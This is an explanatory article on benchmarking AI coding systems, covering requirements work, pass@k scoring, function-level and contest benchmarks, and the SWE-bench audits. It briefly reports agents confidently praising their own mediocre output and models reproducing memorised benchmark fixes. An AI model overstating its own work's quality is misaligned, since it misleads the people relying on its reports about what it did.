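# Evaluating AI on whole software projects, from requirements to later changes

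## What a software project involves and how coding tests are scored

Software engineering means turning a need into a program and keeping that program useful once people rely on it. Writing code is one part of this work. Large language models, AI systems trained on very large amounts of text and code, now do much of the coding, and researchers measure them with benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks with a scoring rule. In the early coding benchmarks, somebody had already decided exactly what the program must do. On a real project, making that decision takes a good deal of the effort, and a mistake in it is hard to see from the code.

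The manager of a medical clinic might write to a developer, "We need a website where patients can book appointments." The developer couldn't build the right website from that sentence alone, because it doesn't specify how long an appointment lasts, who may book for a child, or what happens when the receptionist gives away a slot by telephone while a patient is viewing it online. A request is underspecified when it leaves open choices that the client's acceptance depends on.

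### From the request to a running website

The April 2026 edition of ISO/IEC/IEEE 12207, the international standard for software life cycles, has fourteen technical processes, from analysis of the business problem to disposal of the old system (ISO, 2026). Seven stages are enough to describe the clinic's project.

Elicitation comes first. ISO/IEC/IEEE 29148, a companion standard on requirements (ISO, 2018), defines it as the use of systematic techniques, such as prototypes and structured surveys, to identify and document what customers and end users need. The developer interviews the manager, sits at the reception desk for a morning and talks to a few patients. The developer learns that a first visit takes forty minutes and a repeat visit fifteen, that one doctor works only on Tuesdays, and that adult children often book for elderly parents. The manager mentioned none of this because everyone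 at the clinic knows it. Some of the notes from elicitation will contradict each other.

Specification turns the notes into written requirements, which are statements of what the software must do or what constraints it must meet. An example is "When a patient cancels at least 24 hours before the appointment, the system shall offer the slot to other patients within one minute." Some teams write scenarios instead, such as "Given a free slot at 10:00 on Tuesday, when two patients try to book it at the same moment, then one gets the booking and the other sees that the slot has gone." *SWEBOK v4*, the IEEE Computer Society's guide to what software engineers should know, recommends scenarios to reduce ambiguity, since each one also serves as a test. The guide adds that scenarios do not by themselves make the requirements complete, because any that nobody thought of will still be missing.

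Design produces a description of the data, the screens and how the parts connect. For example, the developer might decide to store each appointment with a start time and a length, so that long and short visits fit in one diary. Implementation produces the code. Testing produces a set of checks and a record of which ones fail. It covers both whether the program does what the specification states and whether the specification describes what the clinic wanted. Release puts the program on a server and moves the existing bookings into it, which produces a service that patients can use.

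Six months later the clinic opens a second branch. The developer has to find every requirement that assumed a single building and trace it through the design and code to the tests, then produce a new version, ideally with updated requirements and tests. In practice the stages overlap and repeat. ISO (2026) prescribes no particular life cycle model in its 12207 standard and allows teams to run the processes concurrently or in repeated rounds.

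### How an early mistake travels

Suppose the developer never asks how long visits last and writes "appointments take fifteen minutes" into the specification. The database then stores appointments in fifteen-minute slots, the tests check that the code fills those slots correctly, and every test passes. The mistake appears on the first Monday, when new patients who need forty minutes arrive fifteen minutes apart. Fixing it then means changing the requirement, the database, the screens, the tests and all the bookings already made.

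*Two Truths and A Lie?* (Shefa, Salado and colleagues, 2026) repeats the classic engineering estimates of how much more it costs to fix a mistake late. Compared with a fix at the requirements stage, a correction costs roughly 8 times as much in design, 20 times in manufacturing, 100 times at integration and test, and over 1,500 times once the system is in operation. These multiples come from engineered systems that include hardware. The clinic's developer can replace a web page in minutes, so the figures are a poor guide to how much more late fixes cost in ordinary software, though it is plausible that they do cost more.

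When a language model writes the code, it may fill a gap in the specification without asking, so its guess can go straight into the program. Onagh and Nayebi (2026), in *How Specification Explicitness Shapes Failure in LLM-Generated Code*, studied this with 72 people who had taken courses in requirements engineering. The participants wrote a Python program using ChatGPT-4o. One of the two tasks was to suggest free meeting times in a day, which is close to the clinic's problem. A third of the participants prompted the model as they liked. Another third first filled in a light template with the goal, inputs, outputs, acceptance criteria and constraints. The rest filled in a longer template that also asked for rules that must always hold, forbidden behaviour, edge cases and tie-breaks. The researchers then ran 33 hidden tests, automated checks that the participants never saw. On average, the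 programs failed 21.54 tests with free prompting, 19.67 with the light template and 11.38 with the long one, which is 47.2% fewer than with free prompting.

The hidden tests relied partly on "plausible domain rules" that the task description left out, so people scored better if they thought of the same rules as the researchers. In a model that adjusted for the task, the long template's advantage was not statistically significant after correction for multiple comparisons, and only one of its 24 users passed every test. ChatGPT-4o is also an old model, and a current one would probably fill more of the gaps sensibly, but it still could not infer from the prompt that this clinic gives new patients forty minutes. Perhaps more worrying, people who wrote no specification overestimated their programs' performance on the hidden tests by about 23 percentage points.

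Testing is a weaker safeguard when the same model writes the code and then the tests. *On the risk of coding before testing* (2026) describes how faults in generated code reappear as matching faults in the tests, because the model reads the faulty code when it writes them. Errors also persist across later requests. In *FeatureArc* (2026), a benchmark in which AI systems add one feature after another to the same code, the systems passed 70.2% of stages that followed a success and 22.6% of those that followed a failure. Part of that gap may arise because hard projects produce consecutive failures. But when the researchers examined the records of failed later stages, they found defects left over from earlier stages in 72.9% of them.

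### What makes a requirement good

ISO/IEC/IEEE 29148 lists nine characteristics of a well-formed individual requirement and separately covers the qualities of a whole set of requirements. A third edition is in draft. *ImReq* (Inthongsuk, Balee and colleagues, 2026) explains the nine characteristics in plain words. Four criteria are enough to judge most of what a model writes at the requirements stage.

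| Criterion | Meaning | A clinic requirement that fails it |
|---|---|---|
| Correct | It represents what the people concerned actually need | "Patients can book a year ahead", when the clinic plans its doctors' hours six weeks ahead |
| Unambiguous | It has only one possible interpretation | "Patients can cancel up to a day before", which could mean 24 hours or midnight |
| Complete | It needs no further explanation, and the set as a whole leaves out no function or response | "Patients receive a reminder", with no time and no channel |
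| Consistent | No requirements in the set conflict | "Anyone can see free slots" next to "Only registered patients can see free slots" |

A single sentence can be ambiguous, but consistency is a property of the whole set of requirements, as *Rapid quality assurance with Requirements Smells* (2016) notes in its account of the standard. *Using LLMs in Software Requirements Specifications* (2024) likewise grades consistency and completeness for the document as a whole.

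Correctness is hard to test. A reader can often spot an ambiguous sentence without knowing anything about the clinic, but can't tell from the sentence alone whether patients should be able to book a year ahead. Inthongsuk and colleagues built a tool that checks requirements with a language model, and it marks correctness as undetermined unless the user supplies project documents. A benchmark of elicitation therefore needs to compare the result with a record of what the client really wants.

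It also helps if each requirement covers one thing. "Patients can book, move and cancel appointments" contains three requirements, and a website could meet two of them but not the third. Requirements are called atomic when a grader can judge each one met or unmet on its own.

The clinic examples so far are all functional requirements, which describe what the software does. Other requirements, called qualities, describe how well it does it, such as how fast the page of free slots loads or how safely the system keeps medical details. *Advancing Requirements Engineering through Generative AI* (Arora, Grundy and Abdelrazek, 2023) gives both kinds for an app that encourages people with type 2 diabetes to stay active. A notification after 60 minutes of sitting is functional, and encryption of all data in transmission and storage is a quality. The first draft of the notification requirement had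 only "sitting for long", which no tester could have checked. Qualities are easy to neglect in a benchmark because a short automated check can confirm that a booking went through but gives little evidence of whether a stranger could read it.

### How a coding test reaches a verdict

In the usual coding test, a model receives a prompt and writes code, and a computer runs hidden tests on that code. The code passes only if it passes every test. For the clinic, the prompt might ask for a function that takes a day's bookings and the length of a visit and returns the possible start times. One hidden test could supply a booking from 9:00 to 9:30 and a visit length of thirty minutes, then check that the answer includes 9:30 but not 9:15.

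In *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code*, Chen, Tworek and colleagues (2021) introduced HumanEval, a set of short Python problems, and argued for scoring programs by running tests on them. Researchers had mostly compared a program's text with a correct reference solution. But two programs can do the same job with different code, and Chen and colleagues found that wrong programs often resembled the reference more closely than right ones did.

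A coding score is only as reliable as its tests, and weak tests can pass incorrect code. *Is Your Code Generated by ChatGPT Really Correct?* (2023) gave HumanEval 80 times as many tests and repaired some faulty reference solutions. The share of problems that models solved at the first attempt then fell by up to 19.3%. Tests can also fail good work. Terminal-Bench is a benchmark of technical command-line work, and Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents* mentions tasks in it where the tests required a script to be at a location that the prompt didn't specify.

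Models also give different answers on different runs, so evaluators take several attempts at each task. Chen and colleagues supplied the standard estimate of the chance that at least one of k attempts is correct. If a model makes n attempts at a task and c of them pass, then

pass@k = 1 − C(n−c, k) / C(n, k)

where C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b things out of a. The fraction is the share of all possible selections of k attempts that contain only failures, and taking it from 1 leaves the share with at least one success. Say a model makes 10 attempts at the clinic function and 3 pass. For k = 1 the formula gives 1 − 7/10 = 0.30. For k = 5 there are 252 possible selections, of which 21 contain only failures, so the result is 1 − 21/252, or about 0.92. The benchmark's score is the average over all its tasks. A tempting shortcut is to treat 0.30 as the true success rate and compute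 1 − 0.7⁵, which gives about 0.83, but Chen and colleagues show that this estimate is biased.

The same model thus scores 0.30 or 0.92 on the same ten attempts. The higher score applies when someone can pick out the working program from five candidates, which in effect requires already having the tests. The clinic's manager has nobody to do this and will receive one website, so pass@1, the share of tasks solved in a single attempt, is more relevant. Where users need the same result every time, Anthropic suggests measuring the chance that all k attempts succeed. If each attempt has a 75% chance of success, the chance of three successes in a row is about 42%.

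### Coding agents, harnesses and contamination

The models in the early tests wrote one answer and stopped. A coding agent is a language model that can read and edit files, run commands and act on the results over many steps. If asked to build the clinic's website, it might create the files, start the server, read an error message and correct the code. The harness is the software that gives the model these tools and runs its steps.

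An agent's score reflects both the model and the harness, as Anthropic points out, and the harness can matter a great deal on long tasks. While working on long-running applications, Anthropic found that Claude Sonnet 4.5 could not sustain long tasks well when the harness only condensed the earlier part of the session. The engineers had to restart the model with an empty context and a handover file. Two published scores for the same model may therefore differ because of the harness alone. Anthropic also found that agents asked to evaluate their own output tend to praise it confidently even when it is plainly mediocre, which is one reason to have someone or something else judge the work.

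Contamination is the presence of a benchmark's tasks or answers in a model's training data. A contaminated score may reflect memory more than skill. Chen and colleagues wrote their problems by hand because their models had trained on a large fraction of GitHub, the main public site for sharing code, where more than ten public repositories held solutions to problems from one programming contest site. (A repository is a project's full set of files, with its history of changes.) A clinic booking site would have the same problem, since appointment systems are a common student exercise. The forty-minute first visit is less exposed, as long as nobody publishes it with the benchmark.

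### Three questions that need different tests

People who ask whether AI can do software engineering may mean any of three things.

Evaluators may want to know whether a model can do a single stage of a project when it is given the work from all the earlier stages. They could give it a finished specification and test the code it writes, or give it the requirements and ask for the faults. Shefa and colleagues tested whether models could find faults in requirements for engineered systems. The best Anthropic model in their study found a median of 47% of the problems experts had identified, and models almost always missed faults of correctness and necessity.

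Or they may want to know whether a model can carry the project from the manager's one sentence to a working website and then through the second branch. Good results on single stages do not show this. If a model got each of the seven stages right nine times in ten, and the errors were independent, it would get all seven right a little under half the time. Real errors are not independent, so the true figure could be higher or lower. A trial with patients may expose a bad requirement, or the model may build on its own mistake. Only a test that feeds the model's own output from one stage into the next can show whether it can complete the whole project. Such a test needs either a person or a user simulator, a second language model that plays the client, to answer the model's questions.

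Uplift is the change in a person's speed or quality of work from having AI help. Measuring it requires a comparison with people who work without the AI. Onagh and Nayebi's experiment had no such comparison, because all 72 participants used ChatGPT. It measured the effect of writing a better specification for ChatGPT. A benchmark score doesn't measure uplift either. A developer who knows the clinic can supply the forty minutes that the model would have missed, but may still spend a morning reading the model's code even if it passes every hidden test.

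## Contest problems and single functions

The oldest coding benchmarks test only implementation, usually on a very small scale. HumanEval, MBPP, APPS and LiveCodeBench all use hidden tests to grade code for a single function or puzzle, though their problems come from different sources.

### How the four benchmarks are built

HumanEval consists of 164 Python problems. The model receives the first line of a function, which gives its name and inputs, and a comment describing what the function must return, often with examples. It then writes the rest. A problem in this style for the clinic could look like this:

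```python
def overlaps(a, b):
    """Each appointment is a pair (start, end), in minutes after
    midnight on the same day, with start < end. Return True if the
    two appointments overlap. An appointment that starts exactly
    when the other ends does not overlap it.

    >>> overlaps((540, 570), (560, 600))
    True
    >>> overlaps((540, 570), (570, 600))
    False
    """
```

A function that checks whether two appointments overlap needs only one line, `return a[0] < b[1] and b[0] < a[1]`. The hidden tests might swap the two appointments, put one inside the other or supply two identical ones. *Software Development Life Cycle Perspective*, a survey of coding benchmarks by Wang, Li and colleagues (2025), gives an average of 9.6 tests per HumanEval problem.

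MBPP is simpler still. *SWE-Bench Pro* (2025) describes it as roughly 1,000 crowd-sourced Python problems for entry-level programmers. Each has a short English description, a reference solution and three tests.

APPS contains about 10,000 problems from sites such as Codeforces and Kattis, where programmers compete to solve puzzles. It also includes more than 130,000 tests and 230,000 reference solutions. A contest problem typically describes a situation and specifies an exact format for the input and output, along with limits on running time. Finding a method that is both correct and fast enough is often harder than writing the code.

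HumanEval, MBPP and APPS are fixed sets, so contamination becomes more likely as copies of the problems and answers spread. LiveCodeBench keeps adding new contest problems, so evaluators can exclude any that appeared before a model's training data ended. Wang and colleagues consider this free of leakage by design. The protection is temporary, though, because the next model may train on the same problems and on solutions posted since.

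*PerfArena* (2026) points out that LiveCodeBench refreshed the problems but kept HumanEval's pass-or-fail rule. That rule leaves much of code quality unmeasured. *PerfArena* also describes NoFunEval, a benchmark on which models that wrote working code generally did less well on efficiency, security and maintainability.

### From simple functions to contest wins

In 2021, Chen and colleagues introduced HumanEval along with Codex, a model that solved 28.8% of the HumanEval problems on the first attempt and 72.3% when any of 100 attempts counted. *Debugging with Open-Source Large Language Models* (2024) reported scores between 67% and 81% for five open models.

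Even base models, which have not yet been trained to act as assistants or coding agents, can now write most simple functions. In *Before They Can Solve* (Yu, Bukharin and colleagues, 2026), ten open base models scored between 67.2% and 86.0% on MBPP. Developers of the leading models have mostly turned to harder tests of coding agents, according to *Benchmark-Based Comparative Assessment of Publicly Benchmarked Indian Foundation Models* (2026). The best reported LiveCodeBench score in that August 2026 review was 82.6, from OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol.

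Progress in contests was more sudden. In mid-2025, the best model tested on LiveCodeBench Pro, a separate set of contest problems annotated by Olympiad medallists, solved 53% of medium problems and none of the hard ones in a single attempt without external tools, according to *Beyond Confidence* (2026). That September, Google DeepMind and OpenAI ran their systems on the problems of the International Collegiate Programming Contest (ICPC) World Finals, where university teams have five hours to solve twelve problems. Google DeepMind (2025) reported that Gemini 2.5 Deep Think solved ten, which would have placed it second among the teams. OpenAI's system solved all twelve, enough for first place, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI outperforms humans and Google at the world's top collegiate programming contest*.

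The ICPC result is not directly comparable with the earlier score of zero. Willison (2025) learned from an OpenAI researcher that the company's system could run its code but had no internet access. The system could also try a problem more than once. The Decoder reported that GPT-5 solved eleven problems and that an experimental model needed nine attempts at the hardest one. The official contest judge checked each submission.

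An AI system has since outscored the top contestant at the International Olympiad in Informatics (IOI), the main contest for school students. The 2026 event had nearly 400 contestants, and the winner scored 498.27 points (People's Daily Online, *China wins 3 golds, 1 silver at informatics Olympiad*, 2026). *Post-Training Language Models for Gold-Medal Performance in Coding Competitions* (Ginsburg, 2026) describes a specialised version of the Nemotron 3 Ultra model that scored 535.4 out of 600 on the same problems, under the contestants' limits on time, internet access and submissions. The gold medal threshold was 361.12.

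Ginsburg's results on the previous year's problems show where such scores come from. Training on contest problems raised a smaller Nemotron model's score from 130 points to 291, and GenCorrect, which repeatedly generates, evaluates and refines different solutions, raised it to 468. GenCorrect therefore added more points than the training did. It suits contests well because the problem stays the same, so each new attempt can improve on the last. More attempts will not help a developer who has misunderstood what the clinic wants if each attempt repeats the misunderstanding.

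### What the problem setter has already decided

The clinic's booking site could well include the overlap function, but somebody would have to make many decisions to get from the manager's request for "a website where patients can book appointments" to that function.

| Decision | What the function task fixes | What the manager's request leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Length of a visit | Every appointment comes with an end time | How long do new and returning patients need? |
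| Gaps | One visit may start exactly when another ends | Does the doctor need five minutes for notes? |
| Doctors and rooms | The function compares times only | May two doctors see patients at the same time? |
| Status | Both appointments count | Does a slot count as taken while a patient is still filling in the form? |
| Purpose | An overlap is something to detect | Does the clinic ever double-book to make up for missed visits? |
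| Response | The function returns True or False | If a telephone booking and an online booking clash, who keeps the slot? |
| Acceptance | The hidden tests pass | Who at the clinic decides whether the site is good enough? |

A model that writes `overlaps` correctly has made none of these decisions. The comment contains everything it needs, so it has no requirements to elicit, and it doesn't have to negotiate or prioritise. On the real project, the receptionist may want to squeeze in urgent patients, while the doctors may want a strict limit. The clinic might have money for only one new feature before the launch, either text reminders or online cancellation, and a developer who built the less useful one would have made a poor choice even if the code were perfect.

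It also has nothing to revise. When the clinic opens its second branch, one doctor may have an appointment at the old building until 10:00 and another at the new building from 10:00. The function will correctly return False, and every hidden test will still pass. But the doctor needs time to travel between the buildings, so the developer has to notice that the function is no longer the right one and that the booking site needs a rule about travel time.

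Contest problems do test a real skill, because a good solver has to find cases that the statement never mentions. In `overlaps`, a careless programmer could easily miss the case where one appointment lies inside the other, but the correct answer to that case follows from the definition in the comment. To learn whether a doctor needs five minutes for notes, a model has to ask or find a document that contains the answer, because it can't deduce this from the manager's request.

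This argument limits what readers can conclude from a high score, but it doesn't make the score wrong. A perfect HumanEval result, for example, gives no direct evidence of how well a model interviews clients.

### Which stages the benchmarks cover

The narrowness of these four benchmarks would matter less if others covered the missing work. Wang and colleagues checked whether they do by sorting coding benchmarks by project stage. They searched four research databases, followed citations to further papers and ended up with 461. The revised version of the survey covers 178 benchmarks.

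| Stage | Approximate share of benchmarks |
|---|---|
| Requirements | 5% |
| Design | 3% |
| Implementation | 61% |
| Testing | 12% |
| Maintenance | 15% |
| Several stages | 3% |

Wang and colleagues state the first three shares. The other three come from counting the 22 testing, 27 maintenance and 6 cross-stage benchmarks they list.

The survey found no public benchmark for software architecture, database design or requirements management, which means tracking how requirements change and what each change affects. The clinic's second branch requires this tracking. Researchers' use of benchmarks is also skewed toward small coding problems. HumanEval appeared in 62 of the papers, MBPP in 46 and APPS in 23.

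Even the small shares may overstate the coverage. The three benchmarks that the survey lists under elicitation all start from written material: 79 requirements documents, 251 expired contracts, and a mix of industrial requirements documents and tutorial cases. Extracting requirements from a contract is useful, but it would miss the clinic's forty-minute first visit, which the manager never wrote down. Of the 22 testing benchmarks, 16 are about detecting security vulnerabilities, so the 12% share overstates how many test whether a program meets its requirements.

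This count gives a benchmark with a hundred tasks the same weight as one with ten thousand, and assigning a benchmark to a stage sometimes takes judgement. The survey ends in 2025, before much of the recent work on simulated clients and whole applications. The count is still good evidence of where researchers had put their effort by then, but weaker evidence of what they can measure now.

### Why researchers still use them

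Short coding tests are quick and inexpensive to run. A computer can check a HumanEval answer in moments, and repeated checks of the same code normally give the same result. Testing whole applications takes much more time and money. *Vibe Code Bench* (Tran, Nashold and colleagues, 2026) asked models to build complete web applications from written specifications. The top-scoring model took an average of 76 minutes and $11.91 per application, before any grading. A team that trains models can't easily compare fifty versions in a week this way.

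The tests are also clear, so when a model fails `overlaps`, anyone can look at the failed case and see why. Weak tests remain a problem, though adding tests to a function is far easier than finding out why a client dislikes a website. *Idea First, Code Later* (2026) notes that strengthening weak tests can change the ranking of models as well as their scores.

Projects need this skill. If the overlap check is wrong, two patients will arrive for the same slot, however carefully the developer interviewed the manager. Some of the skill also seems to carry over to related tasks. In *TestGenEval* (2024), a benchmark in which models write tests for real projects, models' results correlated more closely with their HumanEval scores than with their scores on either of the other two benchmarks in the comparison, though there were outliers.

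### Whether the scores predict project work

The most ambitious defence of single-function tests is that they could replace longer tests on whole projects. If models that do well on functions also do well on projects, evaluators could run only the short tests and infer project performance from the results.

Benchmark scores tend to rise together. Krakauer (2026), in *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI*, found that all 28 pairs of eight benchmarks were positively correlated. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, used rank correlation in its analysis *Benchmark correlations*. Rank correlation is 1 if two tests put the models in the same order, 0 if the orders are unrelated and −1 if one reverses the other. The median was 0.79 for pairs in the same category, such as coding, and 0.68 for pairs from different categories.

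Much of that agreement may come from comparing old models with new ones. Epoch AI points out that models released years apart will rank similarly on almost any benchmark. Somebody choosing a model for the clinic's website will compare models from the same year, and needs to know whether the test can distinguish between them.

Yu and colleagues come closest to testing this. They compared their ten base models' scores on several short benchmarks with the finished versions' later scores on SWE-bench Verified, a set of real faults to fix in existing repositories.

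| Test given to the base model | Rank correlation with the finished model's SWE-bench Verified score |
|---|---|
| HumanEval: write a function | −0.39 |
| MBPP: write a simple function | 0.09 |
| LiveCodeBench: solve a contest problem | 0.46 |
| CRUXEval-O: predict a program's output | 0.76 |
| RepoBench: complete code using other files | 0.83 |

The negative correlation for HumanEval does not show that models that write functions well are bad agents. With ten models, a rank correlation has to be above about 0.65 or below about -0.65 to be statistically significant at the 5% level, so the first three results are all compatible with no relationship. The companies also trained their models further, in different ways, between the two measurements. Yu and colleagues warn against reading much into single rows.

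Their explanation for the weak results is probably at least partly right. The MBPP scores lay within 19 points of each other, while the finished models' scores ran from 38.8% to 80.6%. A test that nearly every model passes can't do much to distinguish between them. The strong result for RepoBench suggests that a short test can be informative if it resembles the later work, so the evidence against HumanEval as a predictor doesn't apply to short tests in general.

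Contest problems are harder and leave more room for scores to improve, but progress on them may not carry over to whole projects. Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness* found that one general dimension captured about half the variation in benchmark scores, and that a weaker second dimension favoured agentic tasks. The general dimension could reflect one underlying ability, or it could result from developers working on many separate abilities at once. The second dimension is slight evidence for separate abilities. If they are separate, a developer could train a model specifically for the IOI, as Ginsburg describes, without making it better at running a project.

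Benchmark rankings can also be compared with users' preferences. *Copilot Arena* (2025) ranked models by which code completions developers chose while working, and found a rank correlation of 0.1 or less with most of the fixed benchmarks it examined, a group that included LiveCodeBench. *BigCodeArena* (2025), which collected users' votes on generated programs, found a correlation of 0.43 with BigCodeBench, a function-level test that involves calls to several code libraries. Choosing between two pieces of code differs greatly from accepting a finished project, so the low correlations show only that the short tests miss some of what programmers value.

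None of these studies compared function or contest scores with a test that starts from a client's vague request. SWE-bench Verified, the most realistic test they used for comparison, starts from a written report of a problem in existing software.

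## Changes to existing repositories, graded by hidden tests

SWE-bench tests whether a model can change a program that people already use. Suppose the clinic's booking site ran on an open-source program, and a receptionist noticed that cancelled appointments still showed as taken. The receptionist could post an issue, which is a bug report or feature request on the project's GitHub page. A developer might then write a fix and submit it as a pull request, a proposed change that maintainers review before merging into the code. A careful developer would include tests for the fix.

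### How a merged fix becomes a task

*SWE-bench* (Jimenez, Yang and colleagues, 2023) draws its tasks from about 90,000 pull requests to twelve popular Python projects. The researchers kept the merged ones that resolved an issue and also changed the project's tests. They then ran those tests on the code before and after the fix, and dropped any pull request in which no test went from failing to passing. They also dropped those whose code would not install or run, which left 2,294 tasks.

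In each task, the model receives the issue text and the repository as it was before the fix. The issues average 195 words and the repositories about 438,000 lines of code. The developers' fix, which changed 33 lines on average, serves as the reference solution.

Two sets of hidden tests grade the model's patch, its set of edits. Fail-to-pass tests fail on the old code and pass once the fault is fixed. For the booking program, one of these could cancel an appointment and check that the slot becomes free. Pass-to-pass tests pass before and after a correct fix, so they catch a patch that breaks something else, such as the rule against double-booking a doctor. The patch must pass every test in both sets.

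The best model in the original results, Claude 2, resolved 1.96% of the tasks. It wrote one patch per task from files selected by a search program, rather than working as a coding agent.

This method takes little extra work because developers have already written the issue, the fix and the tests. But they wrote them for each other, not to test someone outside the project who could see only the issue.

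### The conversation behind an issue

OpenAI's *Introducing SWE-bench Verified* (2024) gives an example from scikit-learn, a machine learning library. A user noticed that a setting called `copy` had no effect and asked, "Is there anything I am missing?" A developer could reasonably respond by making the setting work, removing it or explaining why it does nothing. The maintainers chose to keep it and warn users that it would be removed in a later version. The hidden test checks for the exact wording of that warning, which the maintainers settled in the pull request discussion, but the model is given only the user's question.

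Participants elicited and specified the requirements in the discussion, but SWE-bench kept only its opening message and the resulting tests. A human contributor could have read the discussion or asked the maintainers what they wanted. A model's failure on this task is therefore very weak evidence about how well it writes code.

OpenAI had 93 Python developers check 1,699 SWE-bench tasks, with three developers on each. They flagged 38.3% for underspecified issues and 61.1% for tests that might reject valid solutions. A serious objection from one developer was enough to exclude a task, and OpenAI excluded 68.3% in total. OpenAI acknowledges that this rule probably removed some good tasks too.

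SWE-bench Verified consists of 500 of the tasks that passed OpenAI's screening. With the best public harness, GPT-4o scored 16% on the full benchmark and 33.2% on Verified. Verified has a larger share of easy tasks, but scores also rose among tasks of similar difficulty, as expected if OpenAI had removed impossible ones. Most of the remaining tasks are small. The developers estimated that fewer than 10% would take more than an hour, and *SWE-Bench Pro* reports that 161 of the 500 need changes to only one or two lines.

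### A requirement that exists only in the tests

By February 2026 the best score on SWE-bench Verified was 80.9%, up from 74.9% six months earlier. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes a review of 138 tasks that o3 had not solved consistently in 64 attempts. At least six engineers reviewed each task, and another team checked any problem they found. The reviewers judged 59.4% of the tasks seriously flawed. In 35.5% of the 138 tasks, the tests enforced details of the code that a correct solution did not need. In 18.8% the tests checked behaviour that the issue never mentioned, and another 5.1% had assorted problems.

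The 59.4% figure applies only to the 138 audited tasks, which a strong model had found hard. That is about 82 tasks, or 16% of the benchmark's 500, and the other 362 were not audited. If those 82 were the only impossible tasks, a perfect programmer who had never seen the answers would score about 84%, and the leading models were already close to that.

One of the 82 comes from pylint, a program that checks Python code for mistakes. Pylint includes pyreverse, a tool that draws diagrams of a program's classes. A user complained that pyreverse ignored type hints, which state what kind of value a Python variable should hold. The user's example contained `a: str = None`, and they wanted the diagram to show `a : String`.

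A model could solve this by making the existing drawing code read the type hint. The developers who wrote the original fix also created a new function, `get_annotation`, and their test file contains this line:

```python
from pylint.pyreverse.utils import get_annotation, get_visibility, infer_node
```

If the model's patch has no function of that name in that file, Python stops at this line with an import error. None of the tests in the test file can run, so the patch fails even if it draws every diagram correctly. In effect, the task has an extra requirement, "The file `utils.py` shall contain a function called `get_annotation`". The issue doesn't mention this requirement, and the people who use pyreverse don't need it to get the diagram they want.

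A task from SymPy, a mathematics library, has the other common flaw. Its original pull request fixed three reported faults in one function, but the task description covers only one. Models often fixed that fault and then failed the tests for the other two. The missing requirements were real, since users had reported all three faults. Looser tests would solve the pylint problem, but the model would still not know about the other two SymPy faults. The clinic's forty-minute first visit is a missing requirement of the same kind.

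OpenAI also found contamination. GPT-5.2 had solved 31 tasks that the company considered almost impossible. In one, from the web framework Django, the tests required a setting named `edit_only` that the issue did not ask for. The model's reasoning referred to Django adding such a setting in about version 4.1. To measure the extent of contamination, OpenAI had GPT-5 question three other models, from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, about each task for up to fifteen turns. All three could reproduce the fix or exact details of the description for at least some tasks. Because GPT-5 had the answers, a separate model judge checked that it had not revealed too much.

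The two problems made each other worse. A model that has memorized the original fix can also reproduce the name `get_annotation`, so a flawed task can reward memorization over programming skill. OpenAI stopped reporting scores on SWE-bench Verified and recommended SWE-Bench Pro.

### SWE-Bench Pro writes the requirements out

SWE-Bench Pro, from the data company Scale AI, has 1,865 tasks from 41 repositories. The reference solutions each change at least ten lines, and average 107 lines across about four files. To reduce contamination, the researchers took public code only from projects whose licences make it legally awkward to use the code in commercial products, and bought private code from startups. They published 731 tasks and kept the rest private.

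They also tried to supply what the issues left out. Human writers rewrote each issue and added a list of requirements, plus the names and inputs of any new functions the tests would call. They based these additions on the reference solution and the tests. Rewritten this way, the pylint task would have included the name `get_annotation`.

Snorkel AI's *Senior SWE-Bench* reproduces one of the resulting descriptions, a 6,008-character text for a task to make Open Library, an online book catalogue, look up missing details in Google Books. The description specifies which functions to write and in which files, and requires the program to log a warning and skip the record if Google returns more than one book for an ISBN. On a real project, somebody would have had to think of that case and decide how to handle it, but here the description's writers, who could see the solution, had already done so.

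The researchers measured how much these additions helped. GPT-5 solved 25.9% of the public tasks with the full description and 8.4% with only the rewritten issue. Claude Opus 4.1 fell from 22.7% to 8.2%. Each model solved about two thirds fewer tasks, although the tests were the same. Gemini 2.5 Pro Preview, a weaker model on this benchmark, solved 13.5% with the full description, more than either of the other two solved with only the rewritten issue.

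*SWE-Bench Pro* attributes the drop to tests that reject valid solutions. That probably explains most of the drop, but without the requirements a model may also have built something the project didn't want. The comparison can't separate these two causes, though in both cases the model lacks information.

### The audit of SWE-Bench Pro

Scores on the public tasks then rose from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. Looser limits may explain part of the rise. *SWE-Bench Pro* reports the 23.3% for GPT-5 at medium effort with a $2 spending cap per task. At high effort, GPT-5 scored 25.9% under that cap but 41.8% in the main results.

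In July 2026 a second audit, OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*, examined all 731 public tasks. An automated filter flagged 286 of them. AI agents investigated each flagged task, and a researcher made the final judgement that 200 were broken, or 27.4% of the public set. Five software engineers separately reviewed each flagged task and identified 249 as broken, or 34.1%. OpenAI's overall estimate was that about 30% of the public tasks are broken.

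The problems fell into four main categories, which the clinic's cancellation feature can illustrate.

| Problem | A version for the clinic | Likely effect on scores |
|---|---|---|
| Overly strict tests | The tests look for a function called `release_slot`, which the prompt doesn't name | Too low |
| Underspecified prompt | The tests expect a text message to the next patient on the waiting list, which nobody mentioned | Too low |
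| Low-coverage tests | The tests check that the appointment disappears, but not that the slot becomes free | Too high |
| Misleading prompt | The prompt says patients can cancel until midnight, and the tests enforce 24 hours | Too low |

The engineers judged low-coverage tests to be the main problem in 9.4% of the benchmark's tasks, while the agents did so in 4.1%. Such tests matter because they can count an incomplete patch as a success, which makes the flaw easy to miss. If only about 70% of the tasks were sound, a model that scored 80.3% must have passed broken tasks amounting to at least a tenth of the benchmark. Some of those passes could be incomplete patches, and others could come from lucky guesses or memory.

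The 30% figure is an estimate. The true share could be higher, because neither review looked closely at the 445 tasks that the filter passed. It could also be lower, because the reviewers could see the reference solution and were studying tasks already under suspicion, which may have made them quicker to find fault. But the engineers and the agents used different methods and both found over a quarter of the tasks broken, so even a much lower estimate would leave too many broken tasks for a benchmark on which leading models differ by a few points.

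OpenAI withdrew its recommendation of SWE-Bench Pro. As before, it attributed the problems to issues and pull requests, which come out of long exchanges between people and do not always form self-contained tasks. SWE-Bench Pro had tried to reconstruct the missing parts of those exchanges, but in many tasks the reconstruction was incomplete or wrong. OpenAI called for experienced developers to write new benchmarks specifically for testing models.

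### Detailed prompts and flexible graders

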